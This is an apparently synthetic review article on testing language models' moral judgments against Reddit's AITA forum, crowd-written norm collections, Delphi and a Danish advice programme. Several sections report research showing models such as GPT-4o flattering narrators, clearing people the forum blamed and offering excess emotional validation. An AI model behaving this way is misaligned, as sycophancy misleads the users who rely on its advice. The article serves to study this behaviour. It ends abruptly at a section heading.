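# Measuring the Moral Character of Language Models with Human-Written Internet Text

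## What is being measured, and what internet text has to do with it

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. People now ask them about personal quarrels as well as facts, and researchers have tried to measure how the models judge those quarrels. Some tests use moral conflicts that people have described online and strangers have judged. Researchers give the model the same story and compare its judgment with the human one. Much of this work draws on one forum on the discussion site Reddit, r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), where a narrator describes a conflict and commenters decide who behaved badly.

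The aim is to learn something about the model that holds beyond a single answer. A *moral disposition* is a model's stable tendency to judge, advise or act in a certain way in situations with moral content. A model's *moral character* is all of its moral dispositions taken together, and does not include its knowledge of what people call right or wrong. Neither term implies that the model has feelings or deserves blame.

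### One post and two verdicts

The narrator of one AITA post went to a park with other people, could not find a trash bin, and left the group's trash bags on a tree branch. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares a commenter's reply with that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The commenter blamed the narrator, saying that the park has no bins because they attract vermin and that visitors should take their trash with them. GPT-4o said the narrator was not at fault, called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park did not provide bins. Fortune (2026) described this as ChatGPT blaming the park.

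The two replies agree on the facts, but one treats the missing bins as an excuse and the other treats them as an instruction. One post is not enough to show why they differ. GPT-4o may lack the norm that visitors carry their trash out, or it may have the norm but give more weight to good intentions. It may also approve of whoever tells the story. Or the forum's judgment may be the unusual one. Cheng and colleagues note that some critics find Reddit users too harsh, while earlier work found that the forum clears narrators disproportionately often.

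Testing models on many posts can narrow the choice. The same researchers gave eight models 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the narrator and 2,000 in which it had not. In one version of the test, they told the models to answer with only a verdict. GPT-4o cleared 52% of the narrators whom the forum blamed and blamed 5% of those whom the forum cleared. For Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash, these figures were 18% and 47%. The two models had similar overall accuracy (72% and 68%), even though they tended to err in opposite directions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of 11 models, found that the models on average cleared the narrator in 51% of the cases where the forum had assigned blame.

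A lopsided error rate doesn't show whether a model that clears too many narrators is flattering them or applying more lenient norms than the forum does. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the trash-case paper, therefore also had models judge the same conflict as told by the other party.

### How the forum reaches a verdict

*Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021) describes how the community judges a post. Anyone who replies directly to the post must begin with a label and explain the choice. A fifth label, INFO, lets a commenter ask for more facts before judging. Other users vote the replies up or down, and after some time the highest-rated reply becomes the community's judgment. Instead of using the top reply, *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) counts how many commenters chose each label and keeps all the counts. The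 table gives the labels and their frequency in both collections.

| Label | Stands for | Who is at fault | Comments counted by Botzer and colleagues | Share of judgments in Lourie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | the narrator | 372,850 (30%) | 29.8% |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | the other party | 717,006 (57%) | 54.4% |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | all | 79,059 (6%) | 4.8% |
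| NAH | No Assholes Here | no one | 91,903 (7%) | 8.9% |
| INFO | more information needed | undecided | left out | 2.1% |

Given these proportions, a program that answered NTA to every post without reading any would agree with more than half of the individual judgments. That is one reason to test on equal numbers of YTA and NTA posts, as was done with the trash case, and to report the two kinds of error separately.

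### Four things a "moral" score may measure

*Knowledge of common norms* is the ability to state or recognise what people generally count as right or wrong. In the park example, a researcher could test it by asking, without a story, whether visitors should take their trash home when there are no bins. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built a test called ETHICS to measure this knowledge, which they described as "knowledge of basic concepts of morality". They kept only clear-cut examples. ETHICS counts breaking into a building as wrong, for instance, although a firefighter might have good cause to do it.

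*Quality of moral reasoning* is how well a reply identifies and weighs the considerations that matter, such as the search for bins, the animals, and the person who will have to take the bags down. A reply may do this well and still reach a verdict that the forum rejects. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) scored reasoning separately from verdicts. The models generally did better than people without expert training on standard written cases, but several did much worse than people when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details.

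The *verdict or advice* is what the model tells the person who asked. AITA tests record this directly.

*Conduct* is what a model does when it acts through software on someone's behalf, such as by sending a message, spending money or deleting a file. A model's response to a forum post doesn't show its conduct directly, because the model is only commenting on what a person did or is thinking of doing.

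"Character" here means the model's verdicts, advice and conduct, so far as they are stable. Knowledge is not part of character, since a person can know that littering is wrong and still litter. Reasoning is a skill, and it bears on character only where it governs what the model advises or does. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu make the general point in *Crocodile Tears* that "one's competence does not guarantee one's character."

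There is evidence that the four do not always match in models either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that nearly all used the language of the highest stages of moral development, where people appeal to general principles, but some chose actions inconsistent with their justifications. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar), which surveyed 69 papers on moral evaluation from 2020 to 2025, likewise concludes that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether its behaviour conforms to them. Yet all but one of those papers evaluated verdicts, about half asked for justifications, and only two placed the model in an interactive setting where it had to act. Most published "moral" scores are therefore evidence of what models say about a case, but only weak evidence of how they act.

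Researchers define "competence" differently. *Discerning What Matters* uses it to mean the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, summarised by UAB Reporter (2026), it means producing appropriate answers based on morally relevant considerations. That paper contrasts it with "performance", which means producing appropriate answers for any reason.

### How a model acquires its tendencies

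Developers train a model in stages and use human-written text at each one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order.

1. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge and largely unstructured collection of writing. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but has had no training as an assistant.
2. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers train the base model on curated example prompts, each with a reply to imitate.
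3. In *preference training*, they use *preference data*: pairs of replies to one prompt, with one reply marked as better.

Preference training takes two main forms. In one, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a *reward model* to score replies and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. In the other, they adjust the assistant directly on the pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Some developers add other steps, such as a late round of pretraining on a smaller, better collection of text, or practice on problems whose answers a program can check.

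A tendency to judge narrators not at fault could come from any of these stages. The base model may pick it up from the way people write online. The example replies in SFT may be uniformly warm, or the people who compare replies may prefer the one that takes their side. A test of the finished assistant measures the combined result, so it cannot show on its own which stage the tendency came from.

### Three roles for the same text

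Web text has three uses in this research. It is training material, especially for pretraining. Researchers also draw test cases from it, since people have written down far more everyday conflicts than a research team could invent. Finally, the replies and votes under a post provide a record of human judgment by showing what other people thought of it.

AITA can fill all three roles at once, as it does in *ELEPHANT*. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts with the verdict YTA as test cases and the top-voted human comments under them as the baseline. For each of three kinds of flattering behaviour, a model's score was its own rate minus the human rate. To try to reduce flattery, the researchers also turned part of this material into training data. Where the human reply had not affirmed the narrator, they marked a non-affirming model reply as the better of two, and they trained a small open model,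 Llama-8B, on such pairs by DPO. Before this training, the model offered narrators emotional validation at a rate 58 percentage points above the human rate. Afterwards, a version trained specifically against validation scored 3 points below the human rate on posts kept out of the training set.

Holding back posts in this way guards against a model that has only memorized the right answer to each case. The standard is still not independent, because the forum's commenters supplied both the training material and the standard for grading. The result therefore shows that the model moved towards how these commenters reply. It does not show whether the model would be equally frank with people who write differently and about other kinds of trouble.

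Pretraining raises a harder problem, because an outside researcher usually cannot inspect the text for *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. According to UAB Reporter, Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the *Nature* paper, assumes that current models have in effect memorised the internet, including the moral test questions that experts have devised and the commentary on them. Published forum posts carry the same risk, and their verdicts appear on the same page. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers they examined used fixed sets of cases, which may have been in the training data of later models.

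Contamination casts more doubt on agreement with the forum than on disagreement. A model could agree with the forum by repeating memorized verdicts, so high agreement needs the closest check. Memorization cannot easily explain why GPT-4o contradicted the crowd in half of the YTA cases. If those posts were in its training data, something else influenced its answers more.

A bias that a model shares with the forum is harder to detect than a memorized answer. Suppose the forum's regulars judge husbands more harshly than wives for the same act, and a model has learned this from their comments. Scoring the model against those comments would count the bias as accuracy. Testing it on posts kept out of its training data, or on new posts from the same forum, would not reveal the bias.

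A post can also contain information about how it was judged, because narrators often edit their posts after reading the replies. An edit may reveal the verdict or answer an objection. Lourie and colleagues therefore recovered the original wording from a copy that an automated account posts among the comments, and they discarded posts for which they found no such copy.

### Other ways to test, and how the forum tests came about

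Tests built from forum posts remain a minority. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 54% of papers used artificial dilemmas, 35% used staged everyday scenarios and 20% used real-world cases, with some papers using more than one kind. Questionnaires from psychology take little work to run and allow comparison with decades of human answers, but their items are short, general and widely published. Invented dilemmas give the researcher control. Hubbard and colleagues asked models to play a chief executive who can afford either safer factories or less pollution, and could vary which values were in conflict while keeping the format the same. Forum posts don't allow this control, and their narrators have an interest in the outcome, but the posts are long and messy, as real situations are, and come with other people's judgments. Expert-written rubrics list the considerations a good answer should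 mention, so they can assess a model's reasoning, whereas a forum provides only a verdict to match. These rubrics take skilled labour to write, although *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that rubrics written by leading models captured 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones.

The earliest studies in this line examined associations between words rather than responses to cases. Language software represents words as lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts receive similar numbers, so a researcher can calculate whether "steal" lies closer to "bad" than to "good". *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) places a 2022 study by Schramowski and colleagues in this tradition of studying representations. Schramowski and colleagues found that the internal representations of language models arrange moral judgments in ways consistent with human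 perceptions of right and wrong. Such work can detect a moral association, but it doesn't show what a model would say in a specific case, such as to someone with bags of trash and no bin.

Two datasets from 2020 moved the field to described situations, and they treated disagreement in opposite ways. *Scruples* collected 32,766 anecdotes from AITA with 626,714 judgments. Lourie and colleagues placed their work in *descriptive ethics*, the study of what people in fact judge to be right, and treated split votes as information by asking models to predict how a community's opinion would divide. Hendrycks and colleagues gathered more than 130,000 examples for ETHICS, including about 11,000 longer scenarios from Reddit, and had workers relabel examples so they could discard those with low agreement. To find out whether a machine could learn a community's moral judgments, both groups trained a model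 on part of the data and tested how well it predicted the rest.

Once chat assistants were in general use, researchers could give a post to a finished product and see what it would tell the narrator. Snoswell and colleagues count 2 papers from 2020 and 34 from 2024. Over time, researchers went from teaching models the AITA verdicts to using the verdicts as a standard for judging models' advice. Yang and colleagues have since tested three families of openly documented models on the *ELEPHANT* posts at successive stages of training, from the base model to the finished assistant.

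## Choosing the text: who writes, who judges and what they leave out

Choosing the text for such a test also means choosing whose judgment counts as the standard. A model can agree with the judgments in one source and disagree with those in another. Researchers have mostly used four kinds of source. Forum threads contain a personal story and readers' verdicts on the people in it. Collections of written norms contain rules that paid workers composed after reading a short prompt. Theme-labelled posts include annotators' labels for which moral concerns a passage raises. Recordings of advice programmes contain what a panel told someone to do.

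### Stories that forum readers judged

Lourie and colleagues drew the anecdotes in Scruples from AITA posts made between November 2018 and April 2019. In one, the narrator told an insurance salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door, which a friend thought rude. All seven commenters who judged the case sided with the narrator. The median anecdote has eight judgments, although some have thousands.

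Eight judgments give only a rough idea of what a community thinks. If opinion on a case were evenly divided, eight commenters picked at random would still split 6–2 or more unevenly about 29% of the time. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the score of a predictor that knows the true division of opinion on every post but not which commenters happened to vote. They treated the votes on each post as random draws from a hidden division of opinion, inferred which divisions would fit those votes, and averaged the predictor's score over them. The fully informed predictor would score about 0.71 on macro F1, a measure that weights the five labels equally and has a maximum of 1. Human judges scored 0.49 and the best language models about 0.3. Scores on this dataset should be compared with 0.71, because no system can be expected to reach 1.

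Scruples also has a second part, which leaves out the stories. The team took short descriptions of actions from the post titles and paired them at random. For each of 10,000 pairs, five crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) chose the less ethical action. In one pair, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The best model scored 0.78 on this part, and people scored 0.80. Lourie and colleagues took the contrast with the first part to mean that models had more trouble following a long story than making a basic ethical judgment. The models they tested dated from 2020, and current ones read long stories far better.

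### Who posts and who votes

*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) used many more threads than *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, which had used what was then the largest collection. Yudkin and colleagues started from 509,230 posts, dated April 2018 to July 2021, and kept the 369,161 that had at least five comments, along with 11.3 million comments that gave a verdict. After reading several hundred posts, they listed 29 types of dilemma. They had 1,227 people label about 5,000 posts by type, and trained a language model on those labels to sort the rest.

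Most of the dilemmas concern what people in a relationship owe each other. In 44% of posts, the narrator had done, or wanted to do, something the other person disapproved of. In 24%, the narrator had failed to do something the other person wanted or expected. Possible overreactions appeared in 36%, and one post could belong to several types. Family situations made up the largest cluster (21%), followed by the office (8%) and weddings (4%). A test drawn from AITA therefore covers family obligations well but includes little about violence or grave professional misconduct, because people rarely ask strangers whether a plainly terrible act was wrong.

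When the researchers weighted each comment by its upvotes, an average of 31% of the verdicts blamed the narrator. The share was highest for cheating (45%), deliberate dishonesty (43%) and passing judgment on others (43%), compared with 39% for intentional harm. It was lowest for failing to do what someone else wanted (24%). A model that usually doesn't blame people for turning down a relative's request is therefore in line with the forum. Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that the worst harms probably never reach the forum, so the ranking does not prove that people think cheating is worse than deliberate harm.

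To see whether the forum resembles the wider public, the same researchers asked 510 people, chosen to match the US census, to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. Other participants judged these accounts. Across the 29 types, the frequencies in the two samples correlated at 0.73 (where 1 is a perfect match) and the rates of blame at 0.68. These figures compare averages for whole types of conduct. When online workers judged individual AITA posts, their verdicts correlated less closely with the forum's, at 0.59, although some of the gap must come from having only three or four workers per post. The forum is a fairly good guide to which kinds of conduct Americans condemn, but a weaker guide to how they would judge a particular case.

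Much less is known about the judges. Yudkin and colleagues cite a figure that 44% of Reddit users are aged 18 to 29, but this describes the whole site. The forum had over 11 million users in October 2023, and Nautilus later reported 24 million members. Most members never write a verdict, and those who do are anonymous. Some narrators state their age and gender, and Botzer and colleagues used these statements to compare how Reddit users judge men and women. Self-described men were more likely to be judged at fault. That could reflect bias among commenters or a difference in what men and women post about, and verdict counts alone are not enough to separate the two.

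### How selection shapes the verdicts

Commenters hear only the narrator's account, which the other party cannot correct. In 89% of the posts that Yudkin and colleagues analysed, the narrator was also the person whose conduct was in question, and so had a reason to leave out unflattering facts. A model given the same post has the same information as the commenters, so comparing their verdicts is fair, but neither verdict establishes who was at fault.

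Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, found that about 75% of 97,000 posts had a verdict that cleared the narrator. In a separate collection of some 600,000 comments, about 66% cleared the narrator. The two collections cover different posts, but one would expect a gap in this direction when the top comment alone decides a post's verdict, because a modest majority among commenters can then produce a larger one among posts. The forum will therefore look more lenient and more unanimous to a researcher who uses official verdicts than to one who counts comments.

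A test made from AITA's most popular posts may contain even more blameless narrators. Botzer and colleagues applied a program trained on AITA comments to ten other Reddit forums and found that posts whose authors were judged favourably tended to have higher scores. AITA may follow the same pattern.

Early votes also influence later ones. A comment that gains a few upvotes moves up the page, where more people read it and can upvote it. Botzer and colleagues warn of this effect, known as path dependence. Reassuringly, Yudkin and colleagues' blame rates hardly changed when they ignored upvotes and counted every comment once (the two versions correlated at 0.96). But people may have read existing comments before writing their own, which this check cannot rule out, so eight matching verdicts may represent fewer than eight independent opinions. Lourie and colleagues tried to limit the problem by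 counting only direct replies to the post.

Researchers then filter the posts further. Yudkin and colleagues required five comments per post, and Botzer and colleagues required fifty. For *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Sachdeva and van Nuenen kept only the 1,000 most disputed of 3,272 posts because they wanted hard cases. A model will probably agree with the majority less often on disputed posts than on a random sample, so scores from differently filtered sets are not directly comparable.

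Scruples leaves out later edits to posts, which can be a clue to the verdict. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues examined a sample of 5,000 posts and found that 869 contained the word "edit". Commenters had blamed the narrator in 35% of these, compared with about 25% of posts overall. A program could use that difference to predict verdicts without understanding the conflict.

### Norms that paid workers wrote

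Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, also started from AITA but used neither the full stories nor the verdicts. They gathered 104,000 one-line situations:

- 32,000 titles from r/confessions, a Reddit forum where people admit to things
- 30,000 titles from AITA
- 30,000 sentences from a collection of short everyday stories
- 12,000 headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby

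Crowd workers wrote one to five "rules of thumb" for each situation, 292,000 in all, as though explaining acceptable behaviour to a five-year-old. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", their rules included "it is unacceptable to injure a person", "people should not steal" and "it is OK to want revenge". Workers then labelled the rules and the actions in them, recording, for example, how bad an action is, whether it is legal, and what share of people would probably agree with a rule.

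The rules in Social Chemistry show what the workers thought was generally accepted, but not who was in the wrong. For the AITA title "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend", the worker saw only the title, without details a reader would want, such as what she was ill with and what the narrator had promised. Social Chemistry can therefore help test whether a model knows common norms, but not how it weighs them when given the details of a situation.

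The 137 workers were also a narrow group. Of them, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to the English-speaking cultures of North America. They also had 50 workers label the same 400 rules, and found that women and city dwellers expected somewhat more agreement with a given judgment than other workers did.

Most of this material later went into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million short judgments described in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). About 1.5 million entries come from Social Chemistry. The rest come from a set of short moral stories (144,000), a dataset about offensive and biased language (28,000) and the ETHICS benchmark (21,000). The researchers used templates to turn all of it into questions and answers.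 Social Chemistry has only 365,000 sets of labels, so each set must account for about four entries on average. The number of entries is therefore no guide to how many people the Norm Bank represents. Jiang and colleagues describe its judges as primarily educated, white crowd workers in the US.

### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi is a language model trained on the Norm Bank to give moral judgments of short descriptions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, along with a public demo that later received more than four million queries. Delphi judges "killing a bear" to be wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" to be okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" to be wrong. It matched the workers' labels on 92.8% of the examples kept out of its training data. GPT-4, given no special training or example judgments, matched 79.5%.

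Delphi learns from examples instead of principles for two main reasons. First, principles can conflict, as when someone lies to spare a loved one's feelings, and it is hard to write down in advance which should take priority. Second, learning from many people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own moral views. The approach draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could discover people's underlying values by collecting their judgments of many cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice must sometimes overrule common beliefs, but Delphi relies only on the collected judgments.

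Critics responded within weeks. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) called Delphi an inconsistent model of normative ethics, which concerns what people ought to do, although its makers had presented it as describing what people think. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues added that calling an act wrong means saying people should not do it, so a system that issues such judgments promotes norms, whatever its makers intend. Delphi answered "it's wrong" rather than reporting, as a survey can, that most respondents disapprove. The critics also noted that the 2021 Delphi paper called the Norm Bank a "moral textbook" for teaching machines, a term that does not fit a description of public opinion.

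Several of Talat and colleagues' objections would apply even if Delphi had reported its answers as opinion. They argue that such a model at best reproduces the views of one population at one time, and that averaging those views cannot replace the debate through which people revise their norms. They also object that the short descriptions given to Delphi leave out context that can change a judgment, and that many of its answers are not moral judgments. For example, Delphi labeled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is sensible advice about health.

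The 2025 article partly answers this criticism. It describes Delphi as trained to predict the moral judgments of US participants, and presents the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's views "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness of those judgements". The earlier paper said that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time, while the 2025 article says that its predictions match the crowd workers' labels. Jiang and colleagues accept that complete neutrality may be impossible and that a model trained on a crowd will pick up the crowd's prejudices, and they propose adding principles to correct for this. They defend mixing moral rules with social conventions by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between the two. That is a reasonable defence for including manners, but it does not justify including the soy milk example.

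The new wording reflects much of what the critics said about description, but it keeps the word "textbook", and a user who reads "it's wrong" still isn't told whose opinion that is. A model's score on the Norm Bank measures its agreement with a particular group of American workers about very short descriptions. A lower score may reflect worse judgment, a different reading of the descriptions, or different norms.

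### Moral themes and broadcast advice

Some datasets mark the moral concerns that a text raises instead of giving a verdict. They usually rely on moral foundations theory, a psychological account that sorts moral intuitions into authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two of these datasets. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has 34,987 tweets from 2010 to 2017 on public controversies such as Black Lives Matter and #MeToo, each labelled by at least three trained annotators. The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus has 17,886 comments from 2020 and 2021, with labels from 27 annotators. The comments come from 12 forums on US politics, French politics and everyday moral life.

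The themes that appear vary greatly with the setting. When Nguyen and colleagues counted a theme as present if even one annotator marked it, loyalty appeared in 31% of the tweets but only 11% of the Reddit comments. Such labels can help describe the concerns a model raises when it explains itself, but not whose side it takes, since both parties to a quarrel may appeal to fairness. They also miss much of everyday life. Yudkin and colleagues compared their 29 types with the foundations, using a dictionary of moral words, and found almost no correlation (below 0.1) for several types, including lying, violating someone's privacy and failing to do what a partner expects.

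*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes of *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on air since 2003. Listeners send or phone in their problems, and a panel of usually three guests, many of them celebrities or politicians, discusses what to do. In one case, a woman's partner keeps meeting an ex-girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. She doesn't want to forbid the meetings, but she feels he is hiding something. She wants to know what to do, so a verdict of "at fault" or "not at fault" would be of little use to her.

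The researchers transcribed the episodes with speech-recognition software and used language models to list the actions that each panel recommended or advised against. On average there were 6.7 recommended actions per dilemma and 1.4 that the panel advised against. They then made a similar list from a tested model's advice and compared the two in two ways:

- *Stated agreement* is the number of matching actions on which the model and the panel take the same position, divided by the total number of actions on both lists. Two identical lists would score only 0.5 if each action had one match, because the denominator counts both lists.
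- *Explicit agreement* looks only at actions that both mention, and gives the share on which they take the same position.

Of the six models tested, a small one from Mistral agreed most with the panels, ahead of OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5. Agreement with a panel evidently depends on more than general ability.

Kostiuk and colleagues turned to Danish radio partly because Reddit's users are mostly American, and they cite Yudkin and colleagues as concluding that AITA largely aligns with US cultural values. But Yudkin and colleagues compared the forum only with Americans, so their results cannot show that it is closer to American values than to Danish ones. The radio panels also have limits, since producers may prefer entertaining problems to typical ones, and well-known guests may avoid saying anything controversial on air. Because the programme exists mainly as sound, it is less likely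 that models were trained on the answers, but this advantage will weaken now that Kostiuk and colleagues have released the text.

### Access and consent

Most of the early AITA collections came from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts and comments. Yudkin and colleagues state that Pushshift complies with Reddit's terms and that a university ethics board approved their study. Botzer and colleagues also treated their work as human-subjects research and obtained approval. Neither statement covers later use, so a new project would have to check the terms that apply when it collects its data.

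An archive can keep a post after its narrator has deleted it from the site. Lourie and colleagues filtered out deleted posts, along with very short ones and moderators' notices. They used the original wording of each remaining post, which guards against leaked verdicts but can also restore a detail that the narrator later chose to remove.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen instead took only the posts' identification numbers from an archive, requested the posts through Reddit's official interface, and dropped any that had been deleted. This respects narrators' decisions to delete up to the day of collection. It may also distort the sample, if people who receive a harsh verdict are more likely to delete their post. Once researchers publish the full text, later deletions don't affect the copies. Publishing only the identification numbers would avoid that, but the dataset would shrink over time. Researchers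 can also control who receives the data. Jiang and colleagues, for example, ask people to fill out a form before they can use the Norm Bank.

Neither method of collection involves asking the narrators for permission. They wrote to get strangers' opinions about a quarrel, and the partners and relatives in their stories did not agree even to having it discussed online. Botzer and colleagues point out that anonymity encourages people to share sensitive stories and judge them frankly. This openness makes it more harmful if someone recognises the people involved, and a long account of a family wedding may be recognisable without any names.

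### Posts written by AI

All of this work assumes that people wrote the stories and the verdicts. That is a safe assumption for the older collections, because Scruples ends in 2019 and Yudkin and colleagues' data ends in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to invent a family quarrel or tidy up the account of a real one. Nobody can count such posts directly, because a post includes no record of how it was written.

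Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts from January to March 2025 because the models they tested had probably not seen them in training. But chatbots could have written some of these recent posts, and filtering out deleted or very short posts doesn't address this. Older posts are more likely to be written by people, but models are also more likely to have memorized their verdicts.

AI-written text does the most damage in the comments, because the supposed human standard would then be partly model output, and a model could score well by agreeing with other models. It does less damage in the narrator's account. If the narrator had a real conflict and used a chatbot to improve the prose, the case may still be usable, although the chatbot may have made the narrator sound more reasonable. An invented conflict can still test a model's judgment, but it isn't evidence of what people quarrel about.

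Detection software can reduce the share of AI-written posts but not eliminate them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. Removing every flagged post would discard 160 AI-written posts and 40 human ones. Of the 800 that remain, 40 would still be AI-written, so the share would fall from 20% to 5%. The 40 lost human posts would probably not be a random sample, since a detector is most likely to mistake polished, conventional writing for a machine's.

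A sounder approach is to run the same test on posts from before and after late 2022. If a model finds too many narrators blameless in both sets, neither memorized verdicts nor AI-written posts can easily explain the result. If the results differ, the researcher knows that the age of the text matters but not why.

Recorded speech offers some protection against AI-written text, but researchers can still introduce such text when they process the recordings. Kostiuk and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to extract each dilemma from the radio transcripts, and found invented content in 1.3% of the results. They also tested GPT-5, a model from the same family, so some of the wording in its test may have come from a closely related model.

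### Which source suits which question

| Source | Date of text | Who judged | Question it can help answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older AITA threads, including Scruples | 2017–2021 | Anonymous commenters | Does the model blame the same people as the forum, and is it divided where the forum is divided? | One-sided stories; models may have memorized the verdicts |
| Recent AITA threads | 2025 | Anonymous commenters | Does the model judge new cases as it judges old ones? | Unknown share of AI-written text |
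| Scruples action pairs | 2018–2019 | Five or more crowd workers per pair | Can the model tell which of two acts people think worse? | Almost no context |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Published 2020 | 137 workers, nearly all long-term US residents | Does the model know everyday North American norms? | No full story and no verdict |
| Norm Bank | First released 2021 | Mainly educated, white US crowd workers | Does the model share these workers' snap judgments? | Mixes morality with manners and prudence |
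| Moral Foundations Twitter and Reddit corpora | 2010–2017 and 2020–2021 | Annotators applying a psychological theory | Which moral concerns does the model raise? | Does not show whose side it takes |
| *Sara og Monopolet* | Programme on air since 2003 | Usually three invited guests | Does the model's advice match what a Danish panel recommends? | Entertaining cases and cautious guests |

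## Turning posts and votes into test items

A test item needs a story to show the model and a standard for judging its answer. A forum thread supplies the story, but the standard has to come from dozens of comments that may contradict each other, so the researcher must choose a rule for combining them. The researcher must also decide whether to show the post as written, because the model may have been trained on the thread.

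### From comments to a label

Software first has to find the verdict in each comment. For Scruples, Lourie and colleagues wrote rules that search for the forum's abbreviations and their variants, and checked the results by hand on a sample of 625 comments. The rules found 94% of the NTA verdicts and 91% of the YTA verdicts, but only 86% of the NAH verdicts and 78% of the INFO ones. The dataset therefore slightly undercounts the rare labels relative to the common ones.

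Suppose 40 people give a verdict on a post. 12 choose YTA and 28 choose NTA, including the author of the most upvoted comment. The table shows how five rules would record this thread.

| Rule | Record for this thread | What the rule discards |
|---|---|---|
| Top comment | NTA | The other 39 verdicts |
| Majority | NTA | The size of the majority |
| Majority of at least 70% | NTA, but one changed vote would remove the post | All disputed posts |
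| Balanced sample | NTA, if the post is among those drawn | How often the forum blames narrators |
| Full distribution | 70% NTA, 30% YTA | Who voted and why |

The top comment is the easiest standard to collect and matches the verdict the forum announces. But a thread that split 21 to 19 gets the same label as one that split 40 to 0, and a comment expressing a minority view can reach the top because it is witty.

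A majority label uses every verdict but is unreliable when there are few. If 60% of a community would clear a narrator of blame, a typical Scruples post, with eight judgments, would have a majority blaming the narrator 17% of the time and a tie 23% of the time.

Requiring a large majority avoids most of these accidents. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, kept only posts with at least 70% agreement on YTA or NTA. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 11,270 posts in four versions that differed only in the genders of the narrator and the other party. Making the other party a woman multiplied the odds that a model would blame the narrator by 2.7 to 9.2, depending on the model. Clear cases suit a study meant to isolate the effect of gender, but the threshold also removes the posts whose verdicts a small edit is most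 likely to change. Even among the posts they kept, those with changed verdicts had slightly lower human agreement (84–87%, against about 88% for the rest). Changing the genders altered 5–19% of verdicts, and the rate might be higher across all the forum's posts.

A model's accuracy on a balanced sample, with equal numbers of YTA and NTA posts, can differ from its accuracy on the forum's usual mix. On the balanced posts that Cheng and colleagues used, GPT-4o was right 72% of the time and Gemini-1.5-Flash 68%. If 75% of posts cleared the narrator, as in one large collection, the same error rates would give GPT-4o about 83% and Gemini about 60%, widening the gap from 4 points to 23. Separate error rates for YTA and NTA posts are more useful than a single accuracy figure because they do not depend on the mix.

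Keeping the full distribution of votes makes it possible to test whether a model is divided where people are. Lourie and colleagues found that the distribution also helps in training. On their development posts, the language model RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.35 when trained on each label's share of the votes and 0.28 when trained on majority labels. Training on every vote as a separate example gave only 0.24, probably because threads with thousands of votes then dominated. Each thread should therefore count equally, however many votes it received.

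A predicted probability of 50% for YTA is ambiguous. It can mean that people were almost certainly split evenly, or that they all chose the same verdict but the program could not predict which. Lourie and colleagues separated these cases by changing the last step of their models to produce a range of plausible vote shares instead of one probability per label. The range is narrow when the prediction is confident and wide when it is uncertain.

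Many studies also reduce the forum's five labels to two, which can distort the distribution of votes. Suppose 10 commenters choose YTA, 10 choose NTA and 20 choose ESH. Dropping the ESH votes leaves an even split, although 30 of the 40 commenters thought the narrator was at fault. Counting ESH as YTA keeps all 30 votes against the narrator but hides that 20 of those commenters also blamed the other party. A model's label can also omit the other party's blame. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 mini answered "YTA" and then explained that both people were at fault.

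### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

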